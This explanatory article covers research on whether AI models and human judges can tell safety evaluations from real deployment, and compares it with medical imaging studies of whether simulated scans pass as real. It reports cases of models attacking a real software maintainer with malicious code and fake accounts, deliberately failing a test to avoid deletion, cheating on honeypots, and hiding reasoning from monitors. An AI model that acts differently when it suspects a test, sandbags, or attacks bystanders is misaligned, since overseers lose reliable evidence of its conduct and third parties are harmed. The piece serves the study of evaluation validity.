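# Measuring How Well Models and People Can Tell Safety Tests from Real Use

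## What is being measured and why it matters

Companies that build AI models test them for safety before release, and many of the tests are invented scenarios with fictional employers, emails and servers. In this field, an evaluation is a constructed test of a model, and deployment is real use, where the model's actions affect real people and systems. Researchers measure how well models and people can tell the two apart because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than it would in deployment.

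O'Brien notes in *Evaluation Awareness* that the safety policies of three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, tie decisions about deployment and safeguards to risk thresholds, and that evaluations inform those decisions. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as answer questions about making chemical agents. Others measure what it tends to do, such as whether it resists shutdown. Both kinds can give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. It might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or act more cooperatively than it would in real use.

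### From a honeypot to a prediction

A honeypot is an evaluation that gives a model what looks like a real opportunity to misbehave. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe one hundred honeypots they built at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In each, the researchers give the model a cybersecurity challenge and watch whether it launches a supply-chain attack against someone unconnected to the challenge, by slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. The whole environment is fake, so an attack reaches nobody.

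The idea came from an incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a real person's software project and set up fake accounts to pressure that person to approve it.

Suppose a model attacks nobody in any of the hundred scenarios. To conclude that it would also attack nobody in deployment, we have to assume that it behaves in the simulation as it would in the same situation for real, which the scenarios alone cannot show.

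Automated testing depends on the same premise. In an audit with Petri, a tool that developers and outside testers both use, one model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The auditor makes up the scenario, plays the user and writes the results of any commands the target issues. The audit produces a transcript, the full record of the interaction, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the target starts with), messages, tool calls and tool results. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) state in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that the validity of these audits depends on the target behaving as it would in a real deployment.

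Safety tests are not reliable evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can recognize them. For example, one model might never attack bystanders, while another attacks them whenever it helps, unless it suspects a test. If the second model recognizes every honeypot, the two models produce identical results, and running another thousand honeypots of the same quality will not distinguish them.

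AISI had a similar problem when it replayed the July incident in simulation. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, produced no attacks for the researchers to analyse, but its reasoning showed more awareness that somebody might be testing its alignment (roughly, whether its conduct matches what its developers intend). That awareness generally led models not to attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it may explain part of the improvement. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust any conclusion.

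Bad results also become harder to interpret. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the targets were simulated, and a model that thinks nothing is at stake could plausibly behave worse in a test than in use. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real people.

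*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* treats evaluation awareness as a problem of external validity, meaning whether a test result holds outside the test, and argues that without mitigation the conclusions are compromised. However, the experts behind Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues' *Loss of Oversight* (2026) disagreed about whether evidence from misalignment honeypots is meaningful.

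### Saying it, knowing it, acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. People measure it using several methods, which do not all measure the same thing.

Verbalised evaluation awareness is the easiest kind to count. It means that the model writes in its reasoning or answer, without being asked, that the situation looks like a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models.

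Detection ability is how accurately a judge separates evaluation from deployment when asked to. The judge can be the target model itself, another model, a person or a trained classifier. Detection ability and verbalised awareness can move in opposite directions, so tracking only verbalised awareness can make the problem seem to be going away when it isn't. O'Brien cites AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

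Recognising a test sometimes changes how a model behaves. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that contained a hidden note threatening deletion for high-scoring models. It worked out the right answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score. Hobbhahn also reports that removing evaluation awareness from a model increased covert harmful behaviour and that injecting it decreased such behaviour. This is better evidence that awareness causes the change than a correlation would be.

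Two models can have the same information and use it differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot on which Anthropic's Fable models cheat and added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

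A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it notices the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled safety-critical moments, such as warnings and restrictions, in evaluations and in comparable production use. All six did worse in the evaluations, although models that were gaming the evaluations would be expected to do better in them. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its abilities than when it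 treated them as tests of its boundaries.

Recognising real use as real is a separate matter, known as deployment awareness. In the July incident Mythos 5 got this wrong, referring to the people it was attacking as "personas". In the AISI replay, researchers edited the model's summary of its own earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that an attack was harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with sixteen edits, it still attacked in every sample. So a correct answer to a question about the situation is weak evidence that the model uses that answer while it works.

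### Two rough bounds

Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest treating unprompted statements as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and prompted detection as likely closer to an upper bound.

The rate at which models say they are being tested is a lower bound on how often they recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* is about this case. It surveys open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave, and finds almost no stated awareness in most of them. The models may not have noticed the test, or they may have noticed without saying so.

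Asking a judge whether a transcript comes from a test overstates how likely a model is to notice the test unprompted. The question tells the judge that a test is possible and directs attention to clues that a model busy with a task might miss. The judge also usually sees the complete transcript, including mistakes the auditor made after the target had made its choice.

Neither bound is strict. A count of statements can be too high because a model might write "this could be a test" merely as a hedge. Prompted detection can give too low a result if the model deliberately answers the direct question badly.

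The lower bound is probably also getting looser. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let overseers keep track of a model are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working; the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's tests do not establish how often any of them does this uninstructed. Still, a model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can also leave more of its suspicions about being tested unwritten.

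### Hits, false alarms and the ROC curve

The simplest way to measure detection ability is to show a judge one transcript at a time and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. Two numbers come out. The hit rate is the share of evaluation transcripts that the judge correctly calls evaluations. The false-alarm rate is the share of deployment transcripts that it wrongly calls evaluations. A hit rate alone is close to useless, since a judge that answers "evaluation" every time scores 100%. (The 80% for Opus 4.6, as O’Brien quotes it, comes without a false-alarm rate.)

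It helps to ask a judge for a rating instead of a yes or no. The table below shows invented ratings for ten transcripts, five from evaluations and five from real use. Each rating, from 0 to 100, is how strongly the judge suspects that the transcript is an evaluation. The last two columns give the hit rate and false-alarm rate if every transcript rated at or above that row's rating is called an evaluation.

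| Judge's rating | What the transcript really is | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | evaluation | 20% | 0% |
| 80 | evaluation | 40% | 0% |
| 75 | deployment | 40% | 20% |
| 70 | evaluation | 60% | 20% |
| 55 | evaluation | 80% | 20% |
| 50 | deployment | 80% | 40% |
| 40 | deployment | 80% | 60% |
| 30 | evaluation | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | deployment | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | deployment | 100% | 100% |

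A cautious judge with a threshold of 80 catches two of the five evaluations and raises no false alarms. A less cautious judge with the same ratings and a threshold of 30 catches all five but wrongly flags three of the five real conversations. Their hit rates differ because of where they set the threshold, not because one is better at telling evaluations from real use. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes this ability in one number. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. These ratings give an AUC of 0.80.

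The AUC can be understood more intuitively as the chance that the judge rates a random evaluation as more suspicious than a random deployment transcript. Pairing each of the five evaluations with each of the five deployment transcripts gives 25 pairs. The evaluation has the higher rating in 20 of them, which is again 0.80.

Forced choice measures this directly. The judge sees one real and one constructed item side by side and must say which is which, so there is no threshold to set and a judge that suspects everything gains no advantage. Ahlqvist and colleagues use a version in which the target model picks the more realistic of two transcripts. They report the realism win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the target picks the audit. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the target, ordinary Petri audits won 2% of the time. Audits that the model could not distinguish from real use would win about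 half the time.

### How things stood at the end of 2026

Models from more than one company can now recognize tests. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a December summary of reporting by The Decoder. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts in a few months. The lab Neo Research made the finding, and Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

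To look beyond what its models write, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states go through transcripts of automated audits. A second model then scored how far awareness of a test had shaped what Mythos 5.2 did. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated a link to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect on those choices. The objection seems right, because the 43% would include cases where suspicion made the model more careful as well as cases where it made the model careless.

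The highest figure comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. In AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than concluding it, so this figure is only loosely a hit rate, and there is no false-alarm rate to compare it with. If the model had the same thought in 96% of its conversations with real users, the thought would not help distinguish tests from real use. This is more plausible than it may sound, since Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models state awareness of being in a simulation even in deployment. If the model almost never had the thought with real users, the 96% figure would mean that it could tell AISI's tests from real use nearly perfectly.

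## How medical imaging tests whether simulated images pass as real

Radiology researchers have compared simulated images with real ones since at least the 1990s. In *Real and Simulated Clustered Microcalcifications in Digital Mammograms*, Lado (1997) modelled the tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of breast cancer and tested observers on them in an ROC study. Readers of scans face much the same question as judges of AI transcripts, whether what they are seeing is real, and they run into many of the same problems.

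### Why simulate a scan at all

One reason to simulate medical images is to limit patients' exposure to radiation. To find the lowest dose that still gives a usable CT (computed tomography) scan, a hospital would have to scan the same patient several times at different doses. In *Validation of a Low Dose Simulation Technique for Computed Tomography Images*, Muenzel, Koehler and colleagues (2014) tested software that instead uses one higher-dose scan to calculate how the scan would have looked at a lower dose.

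Simulation also supplies cases that are hard to obtain. Kannan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models*, generate images of lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, because some types are scarce in the data that developers use to train diagnostic software. Their own training set had 1,838 solid nodules but only 365 part-solid ones. Xu, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Breast Ultrasound Images*, wanted to let hospitals share realistic images without sharing any patient's data.

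Another advantage of simulated cases is that researchers know for certain that a lesion is present and where it is, because they put it there. A real patient's diagnosis may be uncertain.

### Setting up the comparison

In a typical realism study, researchers shuffle real and simulated images together and ask experts to say which are which. In the low-dose CT study, for example, Muenzel and colleagues scanned one anaesthetised pig at six dose settings, and the software simulated the five lower doses from the highest one. They then prepared 16 views, of organs and bones such as the heart, liver and spine, at each of the five doses. This gave 80 real images, each paired with a simulated image of the same view at the same dose.

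Matching has to be this close because readers can use any difference between the two sets, including differences that have nothing to do with the simulation. The injected contrast agent built up in the pig over the session, and the measured density of its liver roughly doubled. If Muenzel and colleagues had scanned from the highest dose to the lowest, the real low-dose images would have shown more contrast agent than the simulated ones, and a radiologist could have told the two sets apart without noticing any flaw in the software. To prevent this, they ran the doses in random order and took the high-dose scan twice, once at the start and once midway.

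Four radiologists with 3 to 15 years of experience saw the images one at a time and labelled each as original or simulated. Of their 640 labels, 323 (50.5%) were correct. Their individual scores were 47%, 48%, 52% and 55%.

The four radiologists also hardly agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree, ranged from −0.09 to 0.10 across the six pairs. If all four had mistaken the same simulated images for originals, they would have been responding to something in the images, even with an accuracy of 50%. Since they hardly agreed, they seem to have been guessing. However, the 640 labels describe only 160 images, all of one animal on one scanner, so the evidence is weaker than 640 labels would usually provide.

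Tests of realism need real images as a baseline. Rodríguez Pérez, Coolen and colleagues (2021), in *Methodology to create 3D models of COVID-19 pathologies for virtual clinical trials*, asked three radiologists to score nine simulated chest x-rays for realism from 1 to 5, with no real x-rays among them. These scores are hard to interpret, since the same radiologists might not give a real patient's x-ray a 5 either. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem outside medicine in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, when they had three AI models judge whether driving photographs convincingly showed fog, rain, snow or night. The models rejected some genuine photographs, so the fair target for synthetic ones was the acceptance rate of real photographs, not 100%.

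People who know that half the images are fake can adjust their answers to split evenly. Chuquicusma, Hussein and colleagues (2017), in *How to Fool Radiologists with Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoided this in their "visual Turing test". They showed two radiologists 18 screens of 36 lung nodules and told them that each screen could be all real, all generated or a mixture. One radiologist recognised 59% of the real nodules as real and the other 94%. Chuquicusma and colleagues consider it a success that the second radiologist mistook several generated nodules for real ones in every experiment. But a radiologist who called nearly everything real would also recognise most real nodules and miss many fakes.

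### Labels, ratings and pairs

A bias toward answering "real" can make an accuracy figure almost meaningless. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists each judged 150 brain scans, half of them synthetic, and got 48.7% and 52.0% right. Both called about four-fifths of the scans real. Neither flagged synthetic scans noticeably more often than real ones, so there is no sign that they could tell them apart. But a reader who seldom answers "synthetic" gives researchers little information. Some of the scans they labelled real may have looked slightly odd to them, and a yes-or-no label cannot record that.

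A low detection rate can also make fakes seem more convincing than they are. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested x-rays made by general-purpose image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists caught only 45.0% of the fakes, but they wrongly flagged only 7.6% of the real x-rays, so they could tell the two apart fairly well and were just reluctant to call anything fake.

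Confidence ratings avoid much of this, because the researcher can draw a full ROC curve from them. In *An automated toolbox for microcalcification cluster modeling for mammographic imaging*, Van Camp, Punter and colleagues (2024) used a six-level scale, from "extremely confident cluster is simulated" to "extremely confident cluster is real". For each of two simulation methods, they inserted simulated clusters of calcium deposits into real mammograms and mixed 40 of these cases with 40 real ones. Two radiologists rated the set for the method that builds clusters in three dimensions, and one rated the set for the method that draws them in two dimensions to fit the surrounding tissue.

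The AUCs were 0.62 and 0.60 for benign three-dimensional clusters and 0.36 and 0.52 for malignant ones. None of these differences between real and simulated clusters was statistically significant, but a study with so few cases can easily miss a difference that exists. Showing that the two sets are alike requires an equivalence test.

For the two-dimensional benign clusters, the AUC was 0.33, and this time the difference was significant. The radiologist rated the simulated clusters as more realistic than the real ones. An AUC of 0.33 is as far from chance as 0.67, so the radiologist could see some difference between the two sets but got the labels the wrong way round. Someone who learned which look belonged to which set could reverse the answers and score 0.67, so this result is not better than passing.

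Chakraborty, Conant and Johnson (2002), in *Observer performance evaluation of a method of simulating abnormalities in mammograms*, used both ratings and forced choice. They took 25 real mammogram regions with a cluster of calcifications and 25 without, then digitally removed the calcifications from the first group and pasted them into the second. This produced both simulated normal and simulated abnormal images, so readers could not use the presence of a lesion as a clue that an image was fake. Three mammographers rated single images on a ten-point scale, and two other radiologists chose between a real and a simulated image side by side. Neither group did significantly better than chance.

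In a second round, Wang and colleagues took each fake x-ray that a radiologist had missed and that had been generated from a real patient's normal x-ray, and showed it to the same radiologist again next to a real x-ray of the same disease. Detection improved, but someone guessing would get half of these pairs right, so the improvement has to be measured from 50% rather than zero.

Researchers have called a wide range of results realistic. *Characterization of breast masses for simulation purposes* (Saunders and Samei, 2004) reported AUCs of 0.59 for benign and 0.61 for malignant masses in a preliminary experiment, and described the simulated and real lesions as very similar. A larger follow-up study, *Simulation of mammographic lesions* (Saunders, Samei and colleagues, 2006), reported higher AUCs of 0.68 for benign and 0.65 for malignant masses, along with 0.62 for microcalcifications, and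 again concluded that the simulation was realistic. An AUC of 0.68 means that the real mass gets the higher rating in about two out of three random pairs of one real and one simulated mass. The acceptable limit depends on the use, and it is better to set it before seeing the result.

### Which reader, and how much of the image

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They trained an image generator on 9,705 breast ultrasound images from 202 hospitals. They then showed 500 new real images and 500 synthetic ones to three junior and three senior readers, who labelled each whole image as real or synthetic. Two weeks later, the same readers labelled just the lesions, cropped from the same images. In the table, a hit is a synthetic image that a reader labelled synthetic, and a false alarm is a real image that a reader labelled synthetic.

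| Reader | Hit rate, whole image | False-alarm rate, whole image | AUC, whole image | AUC, cropped lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 55.8% | 44.4% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Junior 2 | 48.4% | 23.2% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Junior 3 | 59.0% | 48.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Senior 4 | 22.6% | 8.0% | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Senior 5 | 68.0% | 13.2% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Senior 6 | 35.0% | 15.8% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Junior 3 and Senior 4 had almost the same AUC, but Junior 3 caught more than twice as many fakes because Senior 4 was far more reluctant to call an image synthetic.

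Senior 5 reached an AUC of 0.77 for whole images, while the average across all six readers was 0.61. The average suggests that the images nearly pass as real, but Senior 5's result means they must contain clues that the other five readers missed or did not use. The best reader's result therefore matters more than the average for finding out whether the synthetic images can be recognised at all.

The images can vary as much as the readers. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists correctly classified 61.3% of synthetic polyp images. The images came from two generators. The doctors recognised every image from one of them, in 128 judgements out of 128, and only 22.7% of the images from the other. The average describes neither generator. (There were only four images from each, so the study says more about those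 eight images than about the two methods.)

Seniority made little difference in either study. Residents classified 62.3% of the polyp images correctly, compared with 59.8% for senior doctors. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between their junior and senior groups. Experience diagnosing patients may not teach doctors much about how image generators fail.

Seeing more of the image can also raise or lower a reader's accuracy. Three of the six ultrasound readers did significantly better with the whole image than with the cropped lesion. The opposite happened with the lung nodules from Kannan and colleagues. One radiologist judged 50 real and 50 synthetic nodules and got 66% right when the nodules were cropped, but 56% when they appeared in the full scan.

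A plausible explanation is that the ultrasound generator invented the entire picture, so a wider view gave readers more invented material to inspect. The lung model added a nodule to a healthy patient's scan, so the wider view mostly showed that patient's own anatomy. But a gap of ten images out of a hundred, from a single radiologist, could be luck.

### Looking real and being valid for a task

These studies all test whether a simulated image looks real, whereas virtual clinical trials test whether a simulation gives the right answer to a particular question. The trials simulate the patient, the scanner and often the person reading the images, usually to predict how well a new imaging system will work.

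*Virtual Clinical Trials in Medical Imaging System Evaluation and Optimisation* (Barufaldi, Maidment and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines x-rays from several angles into a set of slices. The simulated masses were plain ellipsoids, 7 mm across. The researchers adjusted the mixture of lesions until a mathematical model of a reader detected them in simulated mammograms about as well as radiologists had detected real lesions in two published clinical studies. They did not ask radiologists whether the simulated masses looked like tumours. They then imaged the same lesions with a simulated tomosynthesis system and compared the result with the clinical studies' tomosynthesis results.

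The AUC in this work measures how well the reader finds lesions, so the target is the clinical AUC rather than the 0.5 sought in a realism study. For masses, the virtual trial predicted that tomosynthesis would raise the AUC by 0.106, and the two clinical studies had found increases of 0.105 and 0.088. For microcalcifications, it predicted practically no change (−0.003), while the clinical studies had found small increases of 0.036 and 0.014, neither statistically significant. The tuning used only the mammography results, so the agreement on masses in tomosynthesis tests the simulation and is not just a product of the fitting.

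The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did something similar on a larger scale with its VICTRE trial. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018), Badano, Graff and colleagues simulated 2,986 patients and found that tomosynthesis detected lesions better than digital mammography, as an earlier trial with more than 400 women had found. Badano notes in a later paper, *In silico imaging clinical trials* (2021), that the virtual breasts had no pectoral muscles and only one type of mass and one type of calcification cluster, and that the software reader was given the locations to check. Even so, the improvement was larger for masses than for calcifications, as in the human trial, and the FDA would have reached a similar decision from either trial.

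Badano had already argued for this approach in *How much realism is needed?* (2017), which calls its own title the wrong question. Badano argues that realism is subjective, and that an image can look realistic without reproducing the features that matter for the device under study. If software will read the image, how it looks to a human may be irrelevant. Researchers have since moved further in this direction. *Complementary roles of virtual and real trials in medicine* (Samei, Vancoillie and colleagues, 2026) adopts a standard of "adequacy-for-purpose". Under this standard, a model is credible if it reliably does the job it is meant for, so one that is good enough for teaching may not be good enough for a regulator.

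The weakness of this standard is that success on one question does not guarantee success on another. Badano warns against extending the VICTRE models to other conditions or comparisons where they might fail. The missing muscles made little difference to a comparison of two breast-imaging systems, but they might matter a great deal in another study. A developer needs real results to check the simulation against, but virtual trials are most attractive where real results are scarce.

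Synthetic images that mostly look real can still be unsuitable for a particular task. Xu and colleagues asked three more radiologists to sort 200 real and 200 synthetic ultrasound images into lesions that need a biopsy and lesions that do not. Two of the three did significantly better on the synthetic images, and one of them had an AUC of 0.71 on real images and 0.80 on synthetic ones. The synthetic lesions were probably more typical of their categories. This didn't visibly harm the training of diagnostic software, since a classifier trained on an equal mix of real and synthetic images did as well on real patients as one trained only on real images. But a hospital that used the synthetic images to test its radiologists would overestimate their skill.

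### What carries over to tests of AI models

Much of the design of a realism study also works for transcripts. A judge should not know which transcripts come from evaluations, or how many do. Each evaluation transcript needs to be matched with a transcript from real use on a similar task. Otherwise the judge can sort them by subject matter, much as a radiologist could have sorted the pig scans by contrast agent. Confidence ratings separate a judge's ability from its caution, and using several judges shows whether one detects something the others miss.

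Forced choice may be less reliable when the judge is a language model. Ruck and colleagues chose single yes-or-no judgements for their AI jury partly because earlier research had found that distracting features reversed about 35% of a model's pairwise preferences, compared with 9% of its absolute scores.

It is less obvious who counts as an expert reader. In the imaging studies, experience with patients did not reliably help people spot fakes. Experience in AI safety research may be just as poor a guide to who can recognise an invented transcript. The tested model is an obvious candidate for judge, since its own suspicion could distort the result.

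Radiologists also can't probe an image the way a model can probe a simulated environment. They can zoom in or adjust the contrast, but the picture stays the same. A model in a honeypot can list the files on a server, look up a company, or message a colleague, and the simulation has to produce a believable response every time. A transcript records only the checks that the model happened to make. Judges might find it entirely convincing, but the same scenario could still produce an unconvincing response in the next run if the model tries a command that nobody prepared for.

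Nothing in a virtual imaging trial behaves differently because it is in a simulation. The missing pectoral muscles in VICTRE could therefore matter only by changing the images, and they made little difference to the comparison. A language model, however, might behave better or worse if it detects that the people in a scenario are invented, and it could detect this from a detail irrelevant to the task, such as an implausible date on an email. AI evaluators therefore can't ignore how realistic a scenario looks as easily as the designers of virtual trials can.

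A honeypot could look exactly like deployment and still contain a more obvious temptation than a model would normally encounter there, just as the synthetic ultrasound lesions were easier to classify than real ones. To detect that kind of error, evaluators would have to compare the simulation's predictions with what happens in real use, as Barufaldi and colleagues did with tomosynthesis.

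## Assembling the evaluation and deployment samples

How well a judge can tell evaluation from deployment depends on which deployment transcripts it is given. Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor re-create 50 real coding tasks with Claude Opus 4.8 as the target, using two methods of making audits more realistic. They then paired the re-creations with real transcripts and asked Opus 4.8 which looked more realistic. When the real transcripts came from all 50 tasks, Opus 4.8 chose the re-creation 27% of the time with one method and 29% with the other. When they paired the same re-creations with real transcripts of the matching tasks, it chose the re-creation less than 20% of the time with either method.

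Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) call the realism win rate "highly dependent on the deployment data" in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. The same is true of accuracy and the AUC. A judge might score 60% against one company's coding logs and 90% against public chats.

### Where deployment transcripts come from

The companies that run AI models have the best deployment data, because they can sample what their users do. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that privacy usually prevents developers from sharing conversations with independent researchers or with one another. Developers also have records of their own internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI both monitor that traffic on a large scale, according to Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation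 audits*.

An outside team can use its own logs instead. Kissane and colleagues took 25 transcripts from Kissane's own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ahlqvist and colleagues used about 3,000 Claude Code transcripts donated by four research fellows. The fellows donated them for internal use only, so other teams can't repeat the comparison on the same data. Such logs are recent and complete, but they cover only a handful of people doing similar work.

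Public collections of coding sessions are broader. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 software projects whose developers chose to publish their logs, and it describes these developers as early adopters who may not represent other users. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions, though nearly all come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *AgentLogs* argues that SWE-chat overrepresents successful sessions because developers have to install a logging tool and save its records with their code. A third collection, TraceLab, removes the prompts and the agent's output to protect privacy, which leaves a judge with almost nothing to read.

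*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) is the usual public source of ordinary chat conversations. The researchers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) still found deeply personal disclosures in the data. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) notes that the latest version leaves out some users who asked to be removed. The consent requirement probably shapes the sample too, since people will avoid some subjects if they know that strangers may read the conversation.

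WildChat is also old and narrow. Its conversations average about 2.5 exchanges. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for writing help and under 7% with a request about code. An audit of a coding agent can run for dozens of turns, so a judge could easily tell it from a WildChat conversation.

Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, used WildChat to estimate how often OpenAI's models misbehave in production, and checked the estimates against private traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. This suggests that WildChat is a tolerable stand-in for everyday chat but a poor one for agent traffic, although prompts that elicit the same behaviour as real traffic may not look like real traffic to a judge.

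Mixing sources gives more variety but can blur what counts as deployment. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) combined twelve sources into 333 deployment transcripts, and concede that the mixture is unlikely to match any company's traffic. Twenty of the 333 come from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. One test set about toxic language supplies prompts for both the deployment and evaluation samples. A judge that recognises such transcripts in the deployment sample as tests is marked wrong, even though it is right.

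### The AISI case study

In April 2026, AISI published *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which separates two reasons why a model might recognise a test. The study tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research.

In each scenario, the target acts as a research assistant inside an AI company and helps change or monitor a model, which is sometimes the target itself. For example, it might have to generate training data that makes a model less inclined to preserve itself. If the goal conflicted with the target's preferences, the target could deliberately do the task badly without saying so.

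In standard Petri, the auditor sometimes gives the target suspiciously convenient tools. Souly and colleagues therefore intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, worked out how it presents its tools and handles long conversations, and built an imitation of Claude Code on top of Petri.

They found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, but the ones that people reviewed were all false alarms. To see whether evaluation awareness might undermine this result, they assembled three sets of transcripts:

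| Set | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | ordinary work that AISI staff gave to Claude Code | real |
| Re-created tasks | the same ordinary work | simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | safety research that the target could sabotage | simulated |

For the second set, a language model summarised the task in each real transcript and the auditor acted it out again in the simulator.

Environment-driven awareness is suspicion caused by flaws in the simulated surroundings, such as an obviously fake tool result, while task-driven awareness is caused by what the model has to do. The deployment transcripts and the re-created tasks involve the same work, so if a judge can tell them apart, the environment is the likely reason. The re-created tasks and the sabotage scenarios share a simulator, so if only the sabotage scenarios stand out, the task is the likely reason.

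Souly and colleagues showed each of the three Claude models, but not GPT-5, pairs of transcripts in random order and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. With real transcripts and re-created ordinary tasks, most models scored below 50%, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, scored 62%. Scores far below 50% would also indicate a difference between the two kinds of transcript, as with the simulated mammograms, but Souly and colleagues describe these scores as near chance. They also put single transcripts into a model's context and asked whether the interaction had been an evaluation. The models answered yes about as often for the real transcripts as for the re-created tasks.

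The sabotage scenarios remained recognisable as tests, though the better simulator helped a little. When Sonnet 4.5 compared sabotage transcripts from the two simulators, it picked the one from standard Petri as more test-like 74% of the time. Every model tested on the new scenarios still rated them as more test-like than real use, often citing the high stakes and the sensitive subject. Unprompted, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%.

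The three sets don't separate the two causes perfectly. The simulator may imitate ordinary coding better than it imitates the inside of an AI company, and a flaw that appears only in the sabotage scenarios would look like task-driven awareness. A fourth set, with the sabotage tasks in a real environment, would separate them, but producing it would mean giving a model a real opportunity to sabotage real research.

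Another weakness is that Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real transcripts, while each judge wrote its own simulated ones, so only Sonnet 4.5 compared two sets written by the same model. The 62% could partly reflect a difference in style between Opus and Sonnet.

The near-chance result also may not hold for newer models. In the same-task comparison by Ahlqvist and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each picked out the re-creation more than 80% of the time, whichever of the two methods the auditor used. That study's simulators and logs differed from AISI's, so better judges may not explain all of the increase in accuracy.

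### When the task itself arouses suspicion

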